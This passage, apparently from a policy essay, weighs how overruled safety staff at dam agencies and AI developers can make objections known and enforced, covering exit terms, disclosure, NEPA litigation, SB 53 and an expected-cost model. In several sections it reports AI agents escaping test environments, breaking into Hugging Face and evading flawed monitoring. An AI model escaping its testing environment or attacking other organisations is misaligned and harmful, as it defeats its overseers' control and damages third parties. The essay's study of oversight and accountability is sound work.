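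A threat to quit also has more force when the departure would hurt the employer. A company that loses the people who train its models falls behind its competitors, but losing a safety researcher who keeps asking for more tests may make the next launch easier. An environmental analyst has more leverage because her agency needs somebody to write a defensible chapter before it can build. A safety researcher's threat to leave is probably most effective when engineers who build the models might follow her.

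"Pacing the Frontier", a 2026 letter asking the US government to slow the development of AI, drew support from well beyond the safety teams. Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed along with Korbak, put the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that they made up 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at frontier developers. The blogger Zvi quotes her estimate in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 of the signatories were OpenAI employees. A company can hardly dismiss 394 people for signing a letter, so each of them took less risk than a lone critic would. Because the letter asked the government to act, they could also sign it without accusing their employer of anything.

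Jacob Coxon took more of a risk when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry. Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the first main stage of building a model. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". By his account, he had been at Anthropic for four months and needed to stay for six before any of his equity vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He still held equity in OpenAI. If the site's counter is right, more than 115 million people or accounts had viewed his post by the next day.

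Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and stayed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. Hubinger's admission may be more useful to an outsider than Coxon's warning, because he is responsible for the work and can still see how it is going.

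Later that month the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown, and Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Staff pressure may not have been the cause, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and the executives had their own reasons to look careful. Coxon's charge was also general. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but was worried about what competition would lead it to do. Anthropic could not resolve that worry by changing a clause or delaying a particular model.

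The reversal of OpenAI's exit terms is stronger evidence that pressure works. The company acted within a day of the Vox report, and the timing is hard to explain otherwise. The demand was specific and easy to meet, while the old terms threatened the savings of everyone OpenAI employed or hoped to hire. Leike's complaint the same week about computing power for safety research had none of these advantages, and OpenAI shut down his team. Wiblin describes a more recent partial success. After critics attacked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately, the company agreed to rewrite some of its limits on state laws, but apparently not the part that would stop states from halting dangerous training.

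Critics who quit also start to lose the inside knowledge that made them worth hearing. Kokotajlo could criticise OpenAI freely but could not reveal its secrets, and he no longer saw its new test results. A former employee's information may be out of date after one or two model releases. Departures also weaken the advocates who remain. Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024. Of ten researchers and other substantive contributors to a December 2023 safety grants announcement, only three were still there.

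For most safety advocates, then, being able to quit is more useful than quitting. A researcher with a standing job offer from a rival can object every month and still take part in discussions about the next launch. Resignation makes more sense if her managers have stopped showing her the evidence, or if she has found something the public needs to know that she can't disclose as an employee.

### Contract terms to check

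A researcher should ask for the exit agreement, the equity plan and any document the plan refers to before she accepts the job. The plan should state that vested shares remain hers whether or not she signs a release. She also needs to know whether the company can buy them back, at what price, and whether it can exclude former staff from a sale. A right to repurchase the shares at a nominal price would be nearly as threatening as a right to cancel them.

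For unvested shares, the important term is the one that covers dismissal. Some plans treat dismissal "for cause" more harshly, so the definition of cause should not include criticism or a vaguely worded breach of trust. If she plans to raise a serious objection, she should know when her next shares vest.

The confidentiality clause should distinguish trade secrets from other unpublished company information, and should name any outside evaluators she may talk to. She should refuse a non-disparagement clause if she can, or at least obtain an exception for safety concerns and the right to disclose that the clause exists.

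Finally, she should ask whether her contract incorporates the company's whistleblower policy. If it doesn't, or if it lets management change the policy at any time, she should not count on a court enforcing the policy.

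## Checking whether an overruled warning can become known

An advocate who cannot risk criticising her employer in public may still have an effect if her objection is in a document that outsiders, such as journalists, judges or legislators, can obtain without her help. Agencies produce several such documents, although officials can remove an objection from most of them, and companies rarely have to produce any.

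### From a biologist's report to a public file

Suppose a biologist at a dam-building agency calculates that a planned dam would release so little water in summer that most of the young salmon downstream would die. Her manager refuses to change the design because larger releases would reduce electricity sales. She puts her figures in a specialist report, the technical study behind one chapter of an environmental review, and the report goes into the project's file.

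The agency's editors then condense dozens of these reports into a draft impact statement. They might replace her finding with "some adverse effects on juvenile fish are possible", which is vaguer but not false. Readers of the draft would not learn that anyone had objected, but if the draft cites her report, they can ask for it and compare the two.

Objections from other agencies are harder to hide, because their comments become public with the statement. If a biologist at the federal fisheries service persuades her managers to send a letter about the summer releases, anyone can read it. NEPA doesn't give the dam agency's own biologist a similar way to make her objections public.

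Members of the public can comment too. Until 2025, regulations from the Council on Environmental Quality required each final statement to discuss any responsible opposing view that the draft had not covered adequately, and to give the agency's response. A fishing club could therefore make the agency explain in writing why it had rejected larger releases, even if the club did not know that the agency's own biologist wanted them. Now that the council has rescinded those regulations, the duty to answer opposing views depends on each agency's own procedures. The Interior Department, for example, no longer requires a draft for public comment in every case, and critics have less to respond to without one.

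If somebody sues, the agency compiles the administrative record. The record should include the biologist's report, because the agency relied on it for the chapter on fish, but may omit the email in which she told her manager he was wrong. Federal appeals courts in Washington, D.C., and on the West Coast let agencies leave out deliberative documents, such as drafts and internal advice, unless the challenger has strong evidence of bad faith.

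Anyone can also request the email under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal agencies' records. The agency is supposed to answer within 20 working days, though many requests take far longer. An exemption for internal deliberations lets it withhold opinions and recommendations that staff gave before the agency decided, but only if it foresees harm from releasing them. It generally still has to release any facts it can separate from the advice, so the requester might receive the salmon figures with the biologist's recommendation blacked out. The agency can no longer use this exemption once the email is 25 years old.

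The Supreme Court considered a similar dispute in *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021). In 2013, staff at two federal wildlife agencies drafted opinions on a proposed rule for power plants' intake of cooling water, which can kill fish. They concluded that the rule would probably jeopardise protected species, but senior officials did not approve the drafts. The Environmental Protection Agency revised the rule, and the wildlife agencies then found that the new version would not jeopardise any species. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked for the drafts, and the Court ruled 7–2 that the agencies could withhold them.

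The rule changed, so the staff may well have won that argument. But without the drafts, outsiders could not check whether the changes had met the staff's objections or senior officials had overruled some.

An analyst can make her objection more likely to survive by putting her figures and conclusion in a signed report rather than an email, asking the editors to cite it, and keeping her recommendations in a separate memo. The agency may withhold the memo, but withholding the report will be much harder.

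### From an employee's message to a system card

At an AI developer, an objection might begin as a message from a safety researcher who thinks nobody is watching a model closely enough during tests. Freedom-of-information laws apply to public bodies, so outsiders can't use them to obtain the message. If she persists, her concern may reach the company's safety reviewers, who advise its executives. The company then decides what to publish in the system card.

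California's SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It does not require the developer to disclose that an employee disagreed, what she recommended or why an executive overruled her. A system card can therefore meet the law's requirements and omit the objection.

Trade secret law gives companies a further reason to keep quiet, although it fits safety objections poorly. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Details of how a company trains a model often qualify. A complaint that executives rushed the tests probably does not qualify under Saunders's distinction between trade secrets and other confidential information, but the researcher's confidentiality agreement may cover it anyway. Since 2016,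 federal law has protected an employee who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or public official to report a suspected breach of law, but not one who reveals it to a journalist.

SB 53 also lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer has to describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator can then ask for the missing text, but will find the objection there only if the document included it.

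Even a report to the government may not become public. To protect the people who make them, SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports and safety staff's disclosures from the state's public records law. From 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymised, aggregated information about the staff disclosures, so outsiders may learn that staff made complaints but not what happened to any particular one.

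Other assessment duties on companies also do not by themselves put anything in public view. European law requires organisations to study the risks of some uses of personal data, but *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) points out that organisations do not share these studies with the public. For automated systems that public agencies use, the paper proposes a process that borrows from environmental impact statements and includes public notice, a comment period and access for outside researchers. A legislature that wants to help overruled staff at companies would have to add similar steps.

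### Two warnings about monitoring at OpenAI

On 29 September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months earlier to warn that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security protocols. OpenAI's models later attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. DT Next and The Straits Times reprinted the article, the latter under the title *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

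The public learned of the warnings only through a leak. The employees were not allowed to speak publicly about such matters, but reporters had seen the messages. The newspaper described the exchanges as previously unreported, although OpenAI had published a technical report on the incident a month earlier.

That report was fairly frank about other mistakes. According to Sabin (2026), *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the report acknowledged early signals that "could have triggered an earlier response". In one case, on-call staff looked into a security alert in June and decided not to stop the evaluation. But a warning that a company's leaders rejected to meet a deadline is more damaging to them than an alert that on-call staff misjudged, so one would expect a company to be slower to volunteer the warning. According to Constantin, the House Democrats who wrote to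 OpenAI in October also complained that its 31 August letter to Congress had not mentioned the employees' emails.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that the company was committed to safety, took any security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said it had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing, and he recognised "a need to move faster". None of the remarks the newspaper printed explained why executives had turned the two employees down.

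This story calls for caution because the full emails are not public, and the newspaper, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, chose what to quote. The executives may have thought that the existing monitoring was adequate. More monitoring might not have prevented the attack, since staff saw the alert in June and let the evaluation continue. But the reported reply gave the schedule as the reason. Other workers told the Times that they had raised concerns about testing for months, and that the company had dismissed them or acted too slowly.

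Outsiders who found security flaws at OpenAI could make their complaints known more easily. Patrick Wardle, a software analyst at a nonprofit, said his report stalled in OpenAI's official channel until he contacted people he knew at the company. He could say so under his own name, and OpenAI acknowledged the flaw in its public release notes. The two employees had to rely on a newspaper that would protect their identities, the same week that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information. The two employees' emails may come out in court, because California's attorney general has sued the company, but that would be long after the tests they discussed.

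### What OpenAI let METR see

After the attack, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to study how its models had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) described the terms in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the models' work, including the models' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the models had exchanged. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

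The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the researchers could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices, where they stayed until ten each night. They had so little time that they left much of the analysis to AI models, which were often unreliable. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, said they learned some of the most important facts on their last day.

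The study's terms would have made an overruled employee hard to find, though the researchers were not looking for one. OpenAI limited the study to events between 26 June and 13 July, but the two employees had written months before the attack. OpenAI also excluded its own investigation and its repair plans. Greenblatt (2026), in a blog post with the same title as the report, adds that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope, which was roughly what the two employees had complained about. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought the study had arguably missed the most important parts of the incident.

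OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. But the report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This lets readers judge whether the cuts matter without seeing the redacted information. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the researchers changed some of its emphasis and tone in response. In a footnote, they say that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions.

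METR has worked under several other arrangements in 2026. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the company's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, but that the review did not change any conclusions. In an earlier pilot study of four developers, the companies could not veto the final report, but they could redact information about themselves or withdraw without METR telling anyone. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

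A separate review in July and August is more relevant to the employees' warning. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents, and they found several flaws. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. Their findings give the two employees some support but do not show that executives ignored anyone.

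The Decoder reports that METR now argues investigators must be able to interview staff. Logs can record what a model did, but an employee is more likely to know who objected beforehand. OpenAI's November agreements with METR and three other assessors partly meet this need. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering source code, training data and "discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work".

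OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo Research may speak to and can withhold information from it for reasons such as security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if any other employee approaches Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work.

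If an engineer who is not on the approved list wanted to tell Apollo that an executive had overruled her about monitoring, OpenAI would find out before she could explain. Apollo might also need OpenAI's confirmation to publish her account. But Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, let it say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. So the public might learn that OpenAI would not confirm something, and a journalist or legislator could at least ask about it.

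### Whether staff would write less candidly

Courts protect agencies' internal deliberations partly because people write more cautiously when they expect outsiders to read their words. If outsiders could obtain every draft, a biologist who wanted to try an alarming estimate on a colleague before trusting it might telephone instead, and the file would contain less. A company may react in the same way. Its managers could tell staff to keep safety concerns out of email, or they could stop inviting evaluators, as METR feared.

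These are good reasons to keep early drafts private, but much weaker reasons to withhold a considered objection, because an advocate who has lost an argument usually wants people to read her memo.

Since 2007, the law has required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to publish a summary review when it first approves a drug with a new active ingredient. The summary must note disagreements within the review team and how the agency resolved them. Managers may not alter a scientific review once it is final. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, approved eteplirsen, a treatment for a fatal muscle disease, against the advice of her reviewers. Ellis Unger, a senior official who opposed approval, appealed, but the commissioner let Woodcock's decision stand. The FDA published Unger's objections and Woodcock's reasons.

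Unger's objections were blunt, so publication does not seem to have made him cautious. But he was a senior official, and one case cannot show how many junior reviewers softened their views or kept quiet. Drug reviewers also have to write a review whether or not they disagree with anyone, so a safety researcher who volunteers an objection might be easier to discourage than they are.

A host could reduce this risk by keeping drafts private and recording only the objections an analyst chooses to file formally. The record could omit her name and state what she recommended, what the manager decided and why. The host could delay publication if the details would help an attacker. The record would also help managers who had good reasons for overruling a warning. If OpenAI's executives had concluded that their monitoring was adequate, a note from the time would now be evidence in their favour.

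### Could an outsider find out?

An employer passes the test if an outsider could learn, without a leak, that a manager overruled an analyst and what reason the manager gave. An advocate can try the test on an old decision that she knows her colleagues disputed.

At an agency, an advocate can compare the specialist reports with the published statement. If a report predicts that most young salmon will die and the statement mentions only possible adverse effects, an outsider could tell that somebody had softened the finding. To learn why, the outsider would need a written response or a decision document that addresses the finding, so the advocate should check whether her agency's current procedures require one.

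At a company, she can check the system card for any recommendation that the company declined. She should also read the company's agreements with outside evaluators to see whether they may interview staff without a manager's approval and whether they may disclose that the company removed something. Permission to disclose removals is worth having even if the company can remove a lot.

If she finds no recorded disagreement in several years of decisions, either her colleagues were never overruled or the host does not record such disagreements. People who have worked there for a while will know which is true.

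## Checking who can sue and what losing costs

An outsider who learns that a manager overruled an analyst still has to give the manager a reason to care. She can embarrass the employer in the press, but she needs a court or a regulator to stop or penalise it. Private people can sue a federal agency themselves, but they mostly have to persuade a public official to act against an AI developer.

### How an angler can challenge a dam

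NEPA has no clause that lets anyone sue over a poor impact statement. Adelman and Glicksman (2020) explain in *Reevaluating Environmental Citizen Suits in Theory and Practice* that every NEPA suit relies instead on the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law that lets people ask a court to set aside an agency decision that harms them.

Some other environmental laws do allow citizen suits. Under the Endangered Species Act, any person can sue an agency or a company that breaks the law, usually after giving 60 days' notice. In one such suit, the Supreme Court in 1978 stopped the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee because it would have wiped out a small fish called the snail darter. Congress exempted the dam the following year. Under NEPA alone, the challengers could have won only a better assessment of the dam's effect on the fish.

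Anyone who sues in federal court also needs standing, a personal stake in the dispute. The plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the Supreme Court held that an environmental group's concern for a Californian valley was not enough, and that the group needed members who used it. An angler who fishes below a planned dam therefore has standing, but someone a thousand miles away who cares just as much about the salmon does not. The agency's biologist probably lacks standing too, because losing an argument at work is not a concrete injury. Courts relax one part of the test for procedural duties like NEPA's, so the angler need not prove that a better environmental impact statement would have saved the fish.

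Standing to sue is easier to show for a dam than for an AI model, because a dam causes harm in a particular place. Hugging Face could show an injury after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, but in June, before the break-in, it had no more reason to sue than thousands of other companies. A law that let "any person" sue over a poor risk assessment could run into this problem in federal court.

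### What a judge does with a poor impact statement

Courts gave NEPA its force in *Calvert Cliffs* (1971), a case about a nuclear plant on Chesapeake Bay. Under the Atomic Energy Commission's rules, an environmental report had to accompany each licence application, but the board hearing the application could ignore the report unless somebody objected. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected this. Judge Skelly Wright wrote that courts had to make sure Congress's purposes were not "lost or misdirected in the vast hallways of the federal bureaucracy". The commission had to rewrite its rules, which delayed licences for plants across the country.

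Judges now ask whether an agency took a "hard look" at the environmental effects of its plan. They examine the administrative record and can set the decision aside if the agency ignored an important effect or gave an explanation that its own evidence contradicts. If a biologist predicted in a report that salmon would die, and the agency barely mentioned this in its environmental impact statement, the report is very useful to a challenger.

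But it doesn't guarantee a win. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), opponents of the Elk Creek Dam in Oregon relied partly on a memo by two state biologists who thought the dam would harm fishing downstream. The Army Corps of Engineers' experts disagreed. The Supreme Court held unanimously that when experts disagree, an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own. A biologist inside the Corps would have had a stronger position than the two outsiders, because her managers would have had to find another expert to contradict her. The Corps won the case but never finished the dam. Litigation had stopped construction at about a third of the planned height, and in 2008 the Corps cut a notch in the dam to let fish through.

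An agency that loses a NEPA case pays no damages. The court may vacate (cancel) the approval until the agency corrects its analysis, or leave it in force in the meantime. It can also issue an injunction to halt work, but the Supreme Court held in 2010 that a NEPA violation does not automatically justify one. The challenger must show that she is likely to suffer harm that money cannot repair, and the judge weighs that harm against the harm of stopping work. Once the agency has fixed the document, it can approve the same dam again. Losing therefore mainly delays the agency, though it sometimes has to pay its opponents' legal fees.

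### How often agencies lose

Lawsuits over NEPA are rare compared with the number of decisions it covers. Adelman and Glicksman studied cases from 2001 to 2016. Each year, more than 100,000 federal actions were potentially subject to NEPA, and district courts issued roughly 100 orders in NEPA cases. Challengers won about a third of the time.

The odds of a suit are much higher for a full impact statement. Adelman and Glicksman report in *Presidential and Judicial Politics in Environmental Litigation* that each year agencies completed fewer than 200 statements and challengers filed slightly under 100 NEPA suits, about half of them over statements. That is very roughly one suit for every four statements, although several suits can challenge the same statement. Agencies also wrote tens of thousands of the shorter environmental assessments, and even if all the other suits had been about these,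 challengers would have contested fewer than one in 200. A biologist who writes a chapter of an impact statement therefore has far more bargaining power than a colleague who writes an assessment.

Challengers filed about half of the cases in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast and several nearby states, and were 2.5 times more likely to win in district courts there than elsewhere. They were also 2.8 times more likely to win under President George W. Bush than under President Obama. Part of that gap may reflect weaker environmental reviews under Bush, but the judges' politics also mattered. In appeals under Bush, challengers won 38 per cent of cases before panels with a majority of Democratic appointees and 17 per cent before panels with a Republican majority, a difference that almost disappeared under Obama.

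Adelman and Glicksman conclude that private suits are a poor remedy for weak enforcement, because people file them mainly where concern for the environment is already high. This is a fair reason not to rely on litigation to police every agency. But their count of court orders misses projects that managers changed to avoid a suit, where an internal advocate would have had the most influence.

### What the railway case changed

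The Supreme Court had never ruled for a NEPA challenger, though lower courts often had. In *Seven County*, the 2025 railway case, the Court told lower courts to defer to agencies on environmental impact statements. It also reaffirmed a 2004 rule that an agency can disregard effects it has no authority to prevent, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*.

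The Court also made losing a case less damaging for agencies. It said a court need not cancel a project's approval over a flawed impact statement unless there is reason to think the agency might reject the project after further study. Suppose a court finds that a dam agency said too little about how summer water releases affect fish. Before 2025, the agency might have expected to lose a construction season. Now its lawyers can argue that building should continue because more analysis would not have changed the agency's decision.

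A biologist can prepare for that argument by signing a report that shows the design would kill most of the young salmon and a cheap alternative would not. That gives a judge some reason to think the omission affected the decision. A vague complaint about missing data would help much less. The litigation figures above all predate the ruling, so they probably overstate an agency's current chance of losing.

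### Who enforces the AI laws

Only California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives that state's attorney general a similar role, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law lets the public sue over a developer's safety duties, although SB 53 lets employees sue over retaliation.

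An outsider who thinks a developer has broken SB 53 can complain to the attorney general but has to wait for that office to act, whereas a fishing club with a complaint about a dam can file its own lawsuit within the week. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

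The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models and has been able to fine them since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. An official panel of independent scientists can alert it to dangerous models. The Commission's powers are much stronger than those either state has under its new law, but one public body still decides whether to use them.

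Making an attorney general the only enforcer has some advantages. Lawsuits from dozens of rivals and campaigners could delay harmless models, and an attorney general can drop weak complaints before they cost anyone much. But strong complaints can also be dropped, because the office needs the company's cooperation on something else or has too few lawyers who understand the subject.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

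No court has yet ruled on the allegations that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026.

The California Attorney General makes two claims, neither directly under SB 53. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about how safely it tested its models and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. The second is that this testing was a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a considerable number of people at once. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in an environment they could escape, and ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. It also alleges that the company failed to follow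 its own internal policies.

Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these were self-reported incidents, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The state wants court orders, repayment of money gained through unfair practices, the profits from any misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The penalties would total only $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, OpenAI and the foundation that controls it. They could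 be far larger if the court counted a violation for every customer who had read a misleading statement. Even so, an order about testing would probably affect OpenAI more than the penalties, and it would address what the two employees had warned executives about.

Bonta and OpenAI also disagree about what the company has disclosed. In September, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. His office served a subpoena on 1 October, according to the California Attorney General's press release *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), posted the next day. He alleges that OpenAI has since refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about, and that it has supplied only some public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

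OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models did. He said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working constructively with Bonta's office, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He added that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. That complaint doesn't address whether OpenAI misled anyone about its own testing, though it may be a fair criticism of the state's priorities.

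If Bonta's account of the subpoena is right, even a state attorney general struggles to get a developer's internal documents before suing, although a judge can order OpenAI to hand them over during the case.

### Private groups try California's general laws

Four days before Bonta sued, a coalition of nonprofits including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI asked the same court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX from developing new AI models. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the nonprofits, like Bonta, are suing under the law against unfair business practices and for public nuisance.

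A private group can sue under California's unfair competition law only if it has lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with harm from the companies' models, according to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development*. A 2023 California Supreme Court ruling supports their argument, because it held that staff time spent countering an unfair practice can count as a loss. In 2024, the US Supreme Court refused to let groups create federal standing through this kind of spending. So AI safety groups may be able to sue in state court even when they lack standing in federal court.

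However, getting into court is easier than winning. The nonprofits have to convince a judge that developing advanced AI is itself an unlawful practice and that the remedy is to halt an entire industry's work. A suit over one company's misleading safety report would require a much less sweeping ruling, and a researcher's overruled objection would be more directly relevant to it.

Other states have used general laws against OpenAI. Florida sued in June and asked the judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in November. Eight more states sued in October over harm to ChatGPT's users. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) explains that since January 2026, California has barred developers from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. This makes some private claims easier to win,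 and Hugging Face could use the rule if it sued OpenAI.

### One department and one court

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill on the most powerful AI models. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 37-page text, last edited on 29 September, does not name the company and leaves the penalty amounts blank. Outside evaluators would grade the models every 180 days and would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent catastrophic risk.

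Only the Commerce Department could then ask for a stop order, and only the federal district court in Washington could grant one. The risk would have to be as severe as a catastrophic risk under SB 53 and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the bill would bar every other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model. Wiblin adds that the Commerce Secretary would have to personally approve the case and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would not defer to the department's view. An order would expire after 45 days unless the department proved its whole case again.

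The draft would also replace most state rules on safety disclosures, outside evaluation and incident reports, which make up much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. One clause is meant to remove states' power to order a halt to a dangerous model, but a drafting error seems to leave it without effect.

Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that Anthropic's spokesperson told AFP the bill "grants the federal government the ability to block or deter dangerous deployments". The spokesperson added that the bill would require testing, public reports, independent evaluation and strong security, most of which no federal law requires now.

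There is also a decent argument for limiting the government's discretion. The Trump administration barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February, and in June its export restrictions took two of the company's models offline for nearly three weeks. An official who could halt any model at will might do so to punish a company. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, raised this point. He called the bill "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act in the House.

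Many other readers were harsher. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, from thezvi, quotes Nathan Calvin, who argues that the bill would leave people less protected against catastrophe than existing law does. He objects that it would require the judge to consider the harm a stop order might do to the developer, but not the harm it might prevent. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general petition the Washington court as well. This would answer much of the worry about political abuse, because a judge would still have to agree. It would also stop one reluctant cabinet secretary from blocking every case.

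For a safety researcher, the useful part of the draft is the evaluator's duty to report within 72 hours. If she could show an evaluator that a model might soon escape its developer's control, her manager could not keep the warning inside the company. But if the Commerce Secretary did nothing, no one else could take the matter to the court. A warning about a model that harmed users one at a time would not qualify.

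Congress may instead let more protective state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, proposed this in November.

### The expected cost of ignoring an analyst

A manager who wants to ignore an analyst can estimate the price by multiplying four numbers:

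Expected cost = chance of discovery × chance of challenge × chance of losing × cost of losing

Each chance is conditional on the previous step having happened. For example, the chance of challenge is the chance that somebody sues or prosecutes once the problem is known.

Suppose a dam agency's impact statement leaves out its biologist's warning. The agency has cited her report, so there is an 80 per cent chance that an outsider notices the omission, and a 30 per cent chance that someone then sues. The chance of a suit is therefore 24 per cent, close to the one suit for every four statements in the older figures. The agency loses a third of such suits, and each loss causes a year's delay, which costs it $10 million. The expected cost of leaving out the warning is $800,000, so the manager should agree to a $500,000 fish ladder if it would satisfy the biologist.

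*Seven County* might reduce the chance of losing to 20 per cent. If courts also leave the approval in force half the time, the average cost of losing falls to $5 million. The expected cost is then $240,000, and the manager has no financial reason to build the ladder.

For a developer, take OpenAI's revenue. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the company's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. OpenAI has not confirmed this. At that rate, California's maximum penalty of $1 million is about 7.5 minutes of revenue, while a European fine of 3 per cent would be $2.1 billion, or about 11 days. (The European fine would really depend on the previous year's turnover, which would be lower for a company growing this fast.)

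Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a researcher's overruled warning becomes known, since that would probably take a leak. If it does, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the official responsible brings a case, and a 50 per cent chance that he wins it.

| | Agency before *Seven County* | Agency after *Seven County* | Developer, California penalty | Developer, EU fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
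| Chance of discovery | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of challenge | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of losing | 33% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Cost of losing | $10 million | $5 million | $1 million | $2.1 billion |
| Expected cost | $800,000 | $240,000 | $20,000 | $42 million |

Most of these inputs are guesses, and the fines are maximums for a single violation. The formula also leaves out lost customers, private damages claims and staff who resign in disgust, any of which could cost a developer more than a fine.

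### What a delayed release costs

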